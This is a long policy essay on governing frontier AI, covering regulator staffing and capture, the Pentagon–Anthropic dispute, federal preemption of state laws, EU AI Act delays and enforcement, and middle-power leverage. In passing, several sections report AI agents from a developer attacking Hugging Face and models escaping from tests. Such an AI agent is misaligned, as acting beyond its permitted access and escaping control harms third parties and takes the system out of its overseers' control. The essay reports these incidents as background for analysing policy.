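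Banking offers a natural experiment on what happens when a regulator loses most of its inspectors. In 1983 the office that supervised savings and loan associations in several southern states moved from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of its supervisors quit rather than go. John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche compared lenders in the region with similar ones elsewhere and found that, with fewer examinations, the southern lenders took more risks and more of them failed.

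Inspectors also need someone to act on what they find. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that its staff had seen many of the problems but had not forced the bank to fix them quickly enough.

These cases support putting inspectors inside AI developers, with some conditions. The inspectors would need specialists at headquarters who could recognise warning signs like the rust in the filters. The company should have a fixed time to correct a serious finding, after which the matter should go automatically to someone who can issue an order. Seven years is too long for one posting, given the deference that David Beim found among New York's bank supervisors. Two years might be about right, since an inspector needs several months to learn how a developer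 works.

### Who watches the experts?

Contributors to Carnegie's SB 53 study, by Ziosi and colleagues, have moved to funders and research bodies as well as to government and AI developers. Two are now at Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety research. One of its main donors was an early investor in Anthropic. Another contributor works at Transluce, one of OpenAI's assessors. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who joined Anthropic, had co-led the group whose 2025 report became the blueprint for SB 53.

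Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, rarely requires bribery. Officials may go easy on a company that could hire them, or come to see the problem as their friends in the industry do. AISI raises the same concern because it is staffed by alumni of OpenAI and Google, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

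Research on the revolving door between government and industry is mixed. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that US patent examiners granted more patents to the law firms that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues found that lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission were, on the whole, tougher if they later joined firms that defended companies, perhaps because they could demonstrate their skill by being tough. This incentive may be weaker for AI evaluators, because a law firm can admire a lawyer who fought hard against someone else's client, but an AI developer would have to hire the evaluator who delayed its own model.

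A ban on moving between government and AI developers would leave AISI and CAISI with very few recruits. Rules on money are easier to justify. An official who holds shares in a developer should sell them or stay away from its models, which matters more in AI than in most industries because early employees' shares can be worth millions. Evaluators could also wait a year before joining a company whose models they had tested, with the state paying part of their salary so that the wait doesn't deter recruits. Publishing results in enough detail for outsiders to challenge them would also make biased evaluations harder to hide. But in June the Office of Senator Budd (2026), a Republican, published a letter to the White House about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop releasing its findings.

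### Could a stronger state misuse its power?

Capture makes a regulator too friendly to developers. Civil-liberties groups and some developers also fear that a government will use its power over AI to punish critics or demand surveillance tools. This fear has a real basis, because the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic was partly about surveillance.

The government rejected all the limits Anthropic wanted on military use of its models. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an enemy could spy on or sabotage military systems. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

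The courts have disagreed, partly because the government relied on two different laws. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

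Elected governments, not their suppliers, should decide how an army fights, and no general wants a model that its maker could alter during a war. The Pentagon therefore has a case, but it could have bought from another company. A designation goes further than cancelling a contract because it can also affect what other military suppliers use. The majority's reasoning could apply to any company that hosts its own model, since they can all influence their models, but Anthropic differed from the others in having asked for limits.

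The Pentagon did not need an AI safety law to act, and neither do the officials who informally hold up releases. Opponents of regulation can cite this case as proof that the state should not have more power over AI, but keeping CAISI weak would leave the military's power as a buyer intact and deprive the public of a body that could contradict both the Pentagon and the company about what a model can do.

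The dispute is more useful as a guide to drafting a licensing law. Judges tend to defer when officials invoke national security, so a law that let officials refuse a license on that ground alone would invite abuse. The law should limit refusals to listed dangers and forbid the regulator to consider a company's political statements or military contracts. The agency that licenses models should be separate from the departments that buy them, and it should not share information collected for safety with police or intelligence agencies for other purposes. That rule would need an exception for imminent attacks, and a determined government might stretch the exception.

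CAISI has few such protections. According to ABC News, officials recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry, while others think the centre might gain influence and money from being closer to the president. Both could happen. AISI is more productive but not much more independent, because it belongs to a government department and a future minister could tell it to stop publishing.

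Congress could give CAISI's director a fixed term and allow dismissal only for misconduct, but the Supreme Court has been narrowing Congress's power to protect officials from the president this way. A legal duty to publish findings by a set date, and to send the classified parts to a committee that includes the opposition, would probably last longer. A president could still fire the director, but Congress and the press would notice a missing report.

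## Can laws be overridden or delayed after they are won?

Federal law could override California's SB 53, either by conflicting with it or by forbidding states to legislate on the subject at all. Both are forms of preemption. No higher legislature can override the European Union's AI Act, but the institutions that passed it have already postponed parts of it.

### Floors and ceilings

Suppose Congress passed a weak national law that only required developers to publish a safety framework once a year. California already requires much more of a large developer in San Francisco, including incident reports within 15 days and confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. If the national law were a floor, which states could exceed, the developer would still have to meet all of California's requirements. If it were a ceiling, which states could not exceed, the developer would only have to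 publish the annual framework, and California could no longer fine it for hiding a serious incident.

States can set a minimum wage above the federal floor of $7.25 an hour, and California's is more than twice that. Federal meat inspection law is closer to a ceiling, because it bars states from adding their own rules for slaughterhouses. In 2012 the Supreme Court used it to strike down California's rules on pigs too weak to walk. California argued that part of its law only banned the sale of the meat, but the court replied that a sales ban also regulates how slaughterhouses operate.

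If Congress passed an AI law that didn't mention state laws, judges would have to decide whether a company could obey both the federal and state laws, and whether the state law got in the way of what Congress wanted. SB 53 would probably survive that test, perhaps after years of litigation. A movement that supports a federal bill therefore needs the bill to explicitly protect stronger state laws.

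### From a moratorium to a floor

| Date | Measure | Effect on state AI laws | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to July 2025 | Moratorium in the federal budget bill | Would have blocked most of them for ten years | The Senate removed it |
| 11 December 2025 | Executive order 14365 | Directs federal agencies to challenge them | Lawsuits, but no law cancelled by the order itself |
| 4 June 2026 | Great American AI Act, a House draft | Would bar laws on model development for three years | Its sponsors replaced it with the FRONTIER Act |
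| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Would still preempt state safeguards | In committee since 23 July |
| September 2026 | Senate draft | Would override them | Talks stalled, and no text appeared |
| 19 November 2026 | SAFE AI Act outline | Would let states go further | Sponsors still drafting |

The moratorium would have replaced state laws with almost nothing. Its supporters cut it from ten years to five in search of a compromise, before the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, counts two failed attempts at preemption in Congress before the White House published its own preemption framework in March 2026.

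President Trump had meanwhile turned to an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A president can't repeal a state law, and JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* notes that the order displaced none. But the order could lead the federal government to challenge state laws in court. In January the Justice Department set up a task force solely to do this for state AI laws, partly on the ground that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* describes the steps: the Commerce Department refers a law, the Justice Department sues, and a judge has to grant an injunction before anything changes.

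The commerce argument has a poor recent record. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in small pens, although most of the farms were in other states. California had lost a 2012 case over another pig law because Congress had barred states from going beyond the federal rules. Congress had set no such limit in the 2023 case, and an executive order can't set one.

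Even so, Colorado repealed the order's main target without a court ruling against it. The 2024 law was meant to prevent discrimination by AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and the state had already postponed it once. It was the only state law the order named, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026, the Justice Department joined, and the state agreed not to enforce the law against xAI while the court considered an injunction (Jenner & Block, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*). AI Law Wiki's *News DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026) reports that the legislature then replaced the law with one that has no mandatory bias audits and starts in January 2027. No company ever had to comply with the original. Colorado businesses and the governor had wanted changes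 for two years, so the lawsuit may only have hastened them. The federal campaign continued after the repeal, and a new federal proposal in July still cited the old law (Sequeira, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026).

States that kept defending their laws have done better so far. Minnesota banned AI tools that make fake nude images of people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation, and xAI sued five days before the ban took effect. The Justice Department supported the company (Constantin 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). In September the judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. xAI has appealed (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). The company also failed to block California's law on disclosing training data, and that case is on appeal too (Law360,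 *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*). These cases offer little evidence of how a frontier safety law would fare, because neither is about SB 53 and the Minnesota ruling rested largely on timing.

### What the June draft offered in exchange

The Great American AI Act was a compromise. Its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, had long wanted preemption. Its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, accepted a three-year bar on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. In return, the draft included safety frameworks, incident reports, licensed auditors and $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times its current budget. A developer would have had to report a loss of control even if nobody was hurt, which SB 53 doesn't generally require.

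Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the text did not distinguish this from preemption. The draft exempted general laws, so a suit like the one California has since filed against OpenAI could probably have gone ahead.

In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock of LawAI (2026) calls the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed but concludes that it would have done more harm than good as written. Replacing the three state frontier laws with stronger federal versions would have been reasonable. But Bullock expects courts to judge a state law by its effect rather than its wording, as they did in the pig case. The draft's bar on state laws could then have blocked a Texas law against building AI to produce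 child abuse material, and perhaps state rules on chatbots for children that companies can meet only by retraining a model. It would also have blocked new state laws on AI development that might otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029.

### What changed by December

On 16 June, 203 state legislators (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent) asked Congress to remove the preemption clause, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). In July, Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the revised bill still had a preemption clause. The Senate draft that Stan described in September also had one.

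The SAFE AI Act outline dropped the trade. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling", and the Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, wants Utah to be able to set its own safeguards. By then OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, Democrats had gained more than 40 House seats, and the super PAC network that favours preemption had lost all three of its competitive races. It is hard to say which of these mattered most. SAFE also has different sponsors from the June draft, so it is better evidence that different people are leading the negotiations than that anyone changed their mind. Trump would still have to sign the bill, or two-thirds of both chambers would have to override his veto, and his executive order calls for a single, "minimally burdensome" national policy.

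### How much do the state laws differ?

Frontier developers have three very similar sets of state rules to follow, although supporters of one national rule argue that companies can't follow fifty. Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor of the July bill, made that argument in Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. Bullock calls the three states' transparency provisions "substantially identical". New York and Illinois require faster incident reports than California does, along with filings about who owns the company, and Illinois also requires an audit. A developer can deal with most of these differences by reporting incidents within 72 hours and hiring an auditor once a year. SB 53 also lets California accept a federal incident report instead of its own if the federal rules are at least as strict.

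New York removed most of the conflict with California's law by weakening its own law to match, which gave companies their uniform rule without action by Congress. The Carnegie Endowment wrote in 2025 that the RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it, would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it, and IAPP's *The new frontier* reports that the March 2026 amendment brought it "neatly into alignment with California". The changes removed the ban on dangerous releases and cut the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million.

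The argument about small firms is also weak for frontier laws, because the main duties begin at $500 million in revenue. It is stronger for laws on how businesses use AI, since a ten-person company selling recruitment software may face different rules in Colorado, Illinois and California. But the June draft exempted laws on the use and sale of AI, so on paper it offered the least help to small companies like this one, which have the strongest case for it.

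National security is the best reason for a federal law. The federal government has the classified evidence, and it can write and update detailed rules that a state like Illinois can't. Bullock's example of the current gap is xAI, which satisfies SB 53 with a framework that gives only a cursory description of its safety practices. But these are reasons for federal action, which state laws don't prevent. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to forbid Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice made the model unavailable to everyone. SB 53 had been in force for more than five months and did not prevent the Commerce Department from acting.

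One argument for state laws is that they let states try different approaches, but the three state frontier laws are too similar to test many. Illinois's audit is the main exception, and nobody yet knows how well it will work. A better argument is that states have acted faster than Congress, which has passed no frontier law. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* predicts that many developers will follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are, so one large state can affect practice nationally.

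The strongest argument for preserving state authority is that states can act if federal rules fail. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI itself asked California to widen SB 53's definition of an incident, which the state can do in 2027 if it chooses. Under the June draft, California would have had to wait for Congress or the Commerce Department to act until the draft's bar on state action expired, even if the federal rules were failing. A reasonable compromise would be for Congress to replace specific state duties only once an equivalent federal duty is in force, and to leave all other state duties in place.

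### Europe stops part of the clock

The main rules of the EU's AI Act on high-risk uses, such as recruitment, were supposed to apply from 2 August 2026. The Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", and technical standards are meant to turn that phrase into tests an engineer can run. A company that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply. The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to finish by April 2025, but much of the work slipped into 2026.

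In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year "clock-stop" on the Act's rules for both general-purpose models and high-risk uses. Siemens and SAP wanted the Act rewritten rather than delayed. The Trump administration was also threatening tariffs over European digital rules in general. A Commission spokesman said there would be no pause, but in November the Commission proposed one in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, citing the missing standards as a main reason. More than 120 civil-society groups and trade unions opposed the wider set of digital changes as a rollback of rights.

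The companies had a fair point, because it is hard to comply with a rule before anyone has explained what it requires. But industry also had a large part in writing the standards that would explain it. Corporate Europe Observatory, which tracks lobbying, found that 55% of the members of the main AI standards committee came from companies or consultancies. There is no evidence that they were slow on purpose, and committees that work by consensus are often late. Still, under the Commission's first version, the rules would have started when the standards were ready, or by a final deadline at the latest. That would have given anyone who disliked the rules a reason to prolong the drafting.

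The Parliament and the member states removed that incentive when they agreed on fixed dates in May 2026. The rules on high-risk uses now start in December 2027, 16 months late, and those for AI built into products such as lifts and toys start in August 2028, a year late. The deal also gave companies more time to label AI-generated content. Legislators also used the reopening to strengthen the law, adding a ban on AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent.

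Frontier developers got no such delay, and the Commission's power to enforce their duties began on schedule in August 2026. One likely reason is that the Code of Practice was finished by then, so nobody could argue that developers lacked guidance. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) attributes a sceptical view to the analyst Anton Leicht, who argues that the Act has faltered through repeated delays and that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile. The delays have mostly affected other parts of the law, but his claim about fragility is harder to dismiss, because the companies have already asked for a pause on the model rules once and can ask again.

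### Weakening a law that stays in force

Guidance can decide whom a law covers, but it attracts much less attention than a delay, which at least happens in public. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines under which a company that retrains someone else's model takes on a developer's duties if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. This sensibly spares small firms that adapt a model with little computing power, but fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of that threshold. If a campaign disbands when the law passes, the companies' lawyers will comment on drafts of such guidance without it.

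Governments can also fail to staff a law. EU members had until August 2025 to name the national authorities that enforce much of the AI Act, and many missed the deadline. A fixed levy on developers would help fund the staff, and a legislature can also write simple interim rules that apply automatically if the detailed ones are late. The interim rules might be crude, but they would give companies a reason to want the detailed ones finished.

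The simplest way to weaken a law is to leave it unenforced. Only California's Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53, and the state's case against OpenAI relies on other laws. Letting citizens sue would allow enforcement when the Attorney General is reluctant to act, but it could also bring many weak cases over trivial paperwork mistakes. A milder remedy would require the Attorney General to respond publicly to any detailed complaint within, say, 90 days. The Midas Project would then at least know whether the state had examined and rejected its complaints or had never looked at them.

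## Which countries have leverage over frontier AI?

Canada or South Korea could pass every law described so far and still not control how the most capable models are built, because the developers of those models are in the United States and China. Either country would need leverage over a developer or a superpower, and most international bodies that deal with AI lack such leverage.

### Forums with nothing to withhold

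The AI summits began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, where the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement, and neither faced consequences for refusing. In February 2026, the UN General Assembly appointed a scientific panel of 40 experts over American objections. The panel reviews evidence but doesn't prescribe policy.

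Government testers such as AISI and CAISI work together in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are developing shared approaches to evaluation and documentation, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). This work is useful because countries can't enforce a common standard if their testers measure different things, but a country loses nothing by ignoring the results.

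National laws outside the EU add little leverage over frontier AI. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules in twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer and found that only 22% of the provisions relevant to general-purpose AI were in binding law. Only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Elsewhere, the duties mostly apply to firms that use a model, and regulators often can't act until harm has occurred.

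Chatham House, a British think tank that Schwab and colleagues cite, expects meaningful global coordination only after a cross-border AI crisis. If so, the main value of international forums for now is to prepare agreements that governments could adopt quickly. The analyst Anton Leicht doubts that the forums have even this value. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, he writes that most powerful decision-makers on AI seem never to have heard of the campaign for UN "red lines", which would ban the most dangerous uses and behaviours of AI.

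### Market access: Europe's test

The EU can bar companies from selling to about 450 million fairly rich people. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to use this power against developers of general-purpose AI models, wherever they are based.

According to Christoph, the Commission's AI Office first demands documents. The Commission can fine a company that refuses or gives misleading answers, and the maximum fine is the same as for breaking the AI Act's main rules. If the documents aren't enough, the office can evaluate the model itself, appoint independent experts and demand access to the source code. It can then require changes or, in the most extreme case, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding instead of taking further action.

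For a developer with $30 billion in revenue, that maximum is about $900 million. But if a fifth of that revenue came from the EU, losing the EU market would cost the developer $6 billion a year, and its European customers would go to its competitors.

The European Commission started quickly, sending information requests in August to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). By mid-October it had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's agent attacks, having found the documents they volunteered insufficient (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic*). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of both companies could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson said only that officials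 were still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The cases could fail because the AI Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questions whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. The exemption doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions, but the drafters had planned trials in mind, so that limit fits accidental escapes poorly. Bloomberg's sources think the escapes could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the Commission loses that argument, European law will be weakest before a model's release, when outsiders know the least about it.

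The prospect of enforcement may have persuaded Anthropic to give the EU access to its Mythos model. The EU had spent months asking for it. A Commission spokesperson then said the EU would ensure it got access, if needed, once its powers began in August, IAPP reports. Anthropic agreed in June, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. However, Britain's AISI had tested Mythos in April without legal power to demand access, so having a good testing team can sometimes secure access sooner than having a large market.

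European rules protect people elsewhere only if developers change the model itself. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument by Christoph that AI compliance is easier to split by country than data protection was, because a company can train one model and give European officials more documentation about it than it gives anyone else. The opposing view is that the EU's Code of Practice sets safety measures for the model, and that customising a model for each market costs too much. This view looks right for security, at least, because a company can't protect its parameters from theft only in Europe.

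Using this power would also have drawbacks for Europe. After Brussels fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law, President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs. Developers can also withhold their models from the EU, as Meta did in 2024 with its multimodal Llama models, blaming unpredictable regulation. And many European businesses depend on American models, so some of them would be among the first to complain if the Commission banned one.

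Even when the Commission is willing to act, it can be slow. In 2023 it opened a case against the social network X within months of new rules on online platforms taking effect, but it didn't impose a fine until December 2025, and it was only €120 million. Citizens can at least bring the Commission evidence. Its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a complaint tool for anyone who suspects a violation by a provider the AI Office supervises, and a confidential one for whistleblowers.

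### Chipmaking machines and advanced chips

Advanced AI chips depend on suppliers in several middle powers. The Dutch company ASML makes the only machines that can print the finest circuits, using optics from the German company Zeiss. Japanese firms supply many of the chemicals and wafers. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the processors, and South Korean companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory used with them. The United States designs most of the chips, and its export rules also cover some foreign-made machines that use American technology.

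Any of these governments could refuse to license exports, but they would struggle to target one developer. ASML sells its machines to TSMC, which makes chips for nearly every major AI company, so withholding the machines would slow a careful developer as much as a reckless one. The effect would also be delayed, because data centres would keep running their existing chips and TSMC could keep using its current machines until they needed servicing. Taiwan could cut off a single customer much faster, but it relies on the United States for its defence.

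In July 2019, during a political dispute with South Korea, Japan used a chokepoint of this kind by tightening export controls on three chemicals that Korean chipmakers needed. The Korean plants kept running. Their owners found other suppliers and developed some substitutes at home, and Japanese exporters lost business.

China used export controls to win a concession from the United States in October 2025. It announced sweeping controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, and within weeks the United States agreed to suspend a new export rule for a year. China suspended its controls in return. China dominates the processing of these metals and didn't need another government's consent. A democratic coalition might control just as much of the chip supply chain, but it would have to keep several governments in agreement while their own exporters lost sales.

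Leicht calls using the chip chokepoints "economically suicidal", though he thinks desperate governments might do it anyway. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers shouldn't treat the chokepoints as a way to apply pressure, since that would invite the confrontation they want to avoid.

### What Megaspeed shows about leaks

American controls on selling advanced chips to China are the best available test of whether governments can keep chips from a determined buyer. Tom's Hardware reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that used to be part of a Chinese gaming business, became Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia. It imported more hardware than its declared data centre capacity could explain. According to a 2025 letter from Senator Cotton's office, officials found export-controlled chips still in their boxes.

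Nvidia says it banned all sales to Megaspeed in June 2025. But Bloomberg found a later delivery in Malaysia's trade records, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*. Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips, an advanced Nvidia model, that November for roughly $787 million. Nvidia had also told US officials that Megaspeed bought 50,000 fewer chips through hardware partners than it actually did. The import into Malaysia doesn't prove that the chips reached China. Still, if each chip sustained 10^15 operations a second, that one batch could reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations in about 66 days.

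On 8 December prosecutors went further, alleging in an indictment that a Chinese electronics executive ordered servers on Megaspeed's behalf and shipped them to China (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026)). Prosecutors say inspectors saw non-working replicas after the real servers had left. *CEO linked to Megaspeed charged with conspiring to divert Nvidia chips* (2026) values the diverted servers at about $2.5 billion. But Fortune (2026) reported in May that a front company had bought servers worth that much, so the amount that reached China may be smaller. No court has ruled on these allegations. Researchers have also found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Chinese AI models, which suggests that restricted chips do reach China by some route (Outlook India, *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese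 AI Models* (2026)).

Chip controls can still be worthwhile. At about $45,000 a chip, the price in the Malaysian records, $2.5 billion would buy fewer than 60,000 chips. In *The Moonshot* (2026), Leicht estimates that a project to match a leading American developer would need about 3 million. So smugglers might supply enough chips for a large training run, but probably not enough to run a frontier company for years.

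Much of the evidence in the Megaspeed case, including the Malaysian trade records, came from Southeast Asia. A coalition that wanted to withhold chips would therefore need help from Singapore and Malaysia, which make few of the most advanced ones but can see where many of them go.

### Sites, energy, talent and trade

AI developers need land and electricity, which several middle powers can offer. Leicht suggests renewable power in Australia, Scandinavia, Spain and Portugal, nuclear power in France and Finland, and old industrial zones in Germany. A government could offer a site and a grid connection if the developer agrees to admit inspectors and report serious incidents.

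A host country has more leverage over a developer once the data center is built. Before construction, the developer can take its project to another country, so a government that asks for too much may lose the investment. After construction, the developer can't move the data center, so the government can ask for more, though other investors will notice if it breaks its word. The most obvious cost of hosting is that residents may pay more for electricity, and they may object as strongly as American voters did in November. Developers would find it harder to play governments off against one another if those governments agreed on common safety conditions before negotiating.

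Talent gives governments much less leverage. Canada and Britain train excellent AI researchers, but a democracy can't stop them from moving to California. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so Britain can regulate it. But Google bought the company in 2014, and Britain's power to review takeovers on national security grounds covers only deals completed since November 2020. Higher salaries and public computing would keep some researchers at home, but both would be expensive.

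Trade is the broadest source of leverage because a coalition could respond with tariffs, taxes on digital services or limits on public contracts. In 2023 the EU adopted an anti-coercion law that lets it restrict another country's goods, services and investment when that country uses economic pressure to change European policy. The EU could use this law if the United States imposed tariffs in retaliation for an AI fine. But a trade fight puts other industries at risk. German carmakers, for example, may not want to lose American sales over a dispute about AI testing.

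### Pax Silica

The largest existing coalition around the AI supply chain is Pax Silica, which the United States launched in December 2025 to build secure supplies of critical minerals, chips, computing power and AI models. Brookings counts 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and, since June 2026, the EU, which joined after France dropped its opposition. Members can cooperate to withstand Chinese pressure, such as a cut in mineral exports. Pax Silica isn't a safety agreement, and because the United States leads it, members are unlikely to use it to put pressure on American developers.

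Pax Silica could also keep its members from forming a separate coalition. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter, which Brookings quotes. It would bar countries that signed the Pax Silica declaration from belonging to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The likely target was the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan has joined both groups. The letter's wording is broad enough to also cover a group of democracies that wanted its own rules for frontier models. Reuters couldn't establish whether the State Department would send the letter.

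A movement in Japan or Germany could ask its government to propose safety terms within Pax Silica, such as a requirement to warn members promptly when an AI agent escapes. The US government might accept that, because an escaped agent can attack American companies too. It would be much less likely to accept a limit on what American developers may build.

### An agreement for a fifth of the world

The most ambitious proposal for middle powers is a treaty to stop anyone, including the United States and China, from developing superintelligence, which could take effect before either country joined. It would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20% of both world GDP and world population. No member would have to provoke a superpower until then, when all would act together.

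Members would limit exports of AI chips and software to non-members and restrict imports of AI services from them. If a non-member pursued dangerous AI research, members would impose penalties agreed in advance, escalating from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence. The agreement would operate alongside a separate system for verifying compliance.

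Britain and the EU together have enough GDP to meet the first condition. The second is much harder for rich democracies to meet, as the table shows. The shares are rounded and based on International Monetary Fund projections for 2026 and United Nations population estimates.

| Possible members | Share of world GDP | Share of world population | Would the agreement take effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 18% | 5% | No |
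| EU and Britain | 22% | 6% | No |
| EU, Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia | 30% | 9% | No |
| The same group with Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil | 34% | 21% | Yes |
| The same rich group with India | 34% | 27% | Yes |
| EU and India | 22% | 23% | Yes |
| Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea, Australia and India | 16% | 22% | No |

The world has about 8.3 billion people, so members need a combined population of about 1.66 billion. The EU and the five other rich democracies are about 900 million short, with only about 765 million people, because they are mostly small and ageing. India could fill the gap alone. Without India, they would need several large countries, such as the four in the table.

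The EU matters almost as much for the GDP condition. India and the five rich democracies outside the EU account for only 16% of world GDP, so any realistic version of the agreement needs the EU and either India or a large group of countries in Asia, Africa and Latin America. These governments would want something in return, probably including access to AI technology and money for development. India signed Pax Silica in February 2026, so it would also risk its relationship with the United States.

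The population condition would make it harder to dismiss the agreement as a rich countries' club, but it adds little economic pressure by itself. Pakistan would bring about 3% of the world's people, but it controls no chokepoint in the chip supply chain. The EU (including the Netherlands) and India would satisfy the 20% rule without Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which are part of that chain and could go on supplying American developers.

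The EU would also have trouble carrying out the penalties, because all 27 member governments normally have to agree on sanctions and each country issues most of its own export licences. One reluctant EU government could therefore delay a response that the agreement requires all its members to make at the same time.

### Why a member might leave

Leicht expects the United States to try to split any coalition by making separate offers to its members. Britain, for example, might get large data centre investments and a broad exemption from export controls if it left. Canada has already given way to similar pressure. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks over Canada's digital services tax, and two days later Canada announced it would repeal the tax.

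A government may leave even if it wants the coalition to succeed. Suppose Britain values success at $1 trillion and thinks its departure would cut the chance of success from 30% to 28%. Staying is then worth 2% of $1 trillion, or $20 billion, so Britain would do better to accept an American offer worth $30 billion to leave. Every other member can make the same calculation, and if several accept similar offers, the coalition collapses.

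If Britain had put $15 billion into a common fund and would lose it by leaving, departure would cost $35 billion in all, and the $30 billion offer would no longer be enough. Leicht proposes a similar arrangement for a jointly owned AI company. Governments would commit most of their money, staff and computing sites in a form they couldn't take back, and a country that left early would lose its shares.

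The proposed treaty relies more on trade. Countries outside it would lose access to members' AI hardware and software, and membership would become more valuable as the group grew. Members would also share the burden of retaliation, so Washington couldn't easily single one out. Its designers hope each superpower will eventually want to join so that it can help the coalition isolate the other.

Leicht criticises a plan of this kind by ControlAI and the AI safety company Conjecture. He calls it honest about what it would take to change American development, but says it has "no off-ramps and great rewards for defection". That seems right for the early years. A group with little more than 20% of world GDP would be asking its members to give up business with the United States before it could offer them much in return. And if a superpower thought it was close to superintelligence, it might accept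 complete isolation for a while. The only penalty left would then be to invoke the right of self-defence, which could start a war between nuclear powers.

### Steer, trade or preserve choice?

Leicht thinks middle powers should stop trying to steer frontier development. He argues that whenever a European rule becomes a real burden, a developer can get the US government to retaliate, and Europe will back down. Foreign regulation worked better when AI was a technical subject for mid-level officials, before governments saw it as a source of national power. He also thinks safety groups lose influence at home when they ask a country to use its limited leverage on a global cause.

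Leicht also argues that these countries neglect urgent problems of their own. If AI shifts income from workers in Germany to companies in California, Germany can't tax those companies as the United States can. So he wants safety groups to help their governments secure access to good models, prepare for misuse and protect their economies. Since he made this argument, the Commission has begun using its powers and has obtained answers from developers. But it hasn't yet fined or restricted any of them, so his prediction that Europe will retreat once enforcement harms its own interests hasn't been tested.

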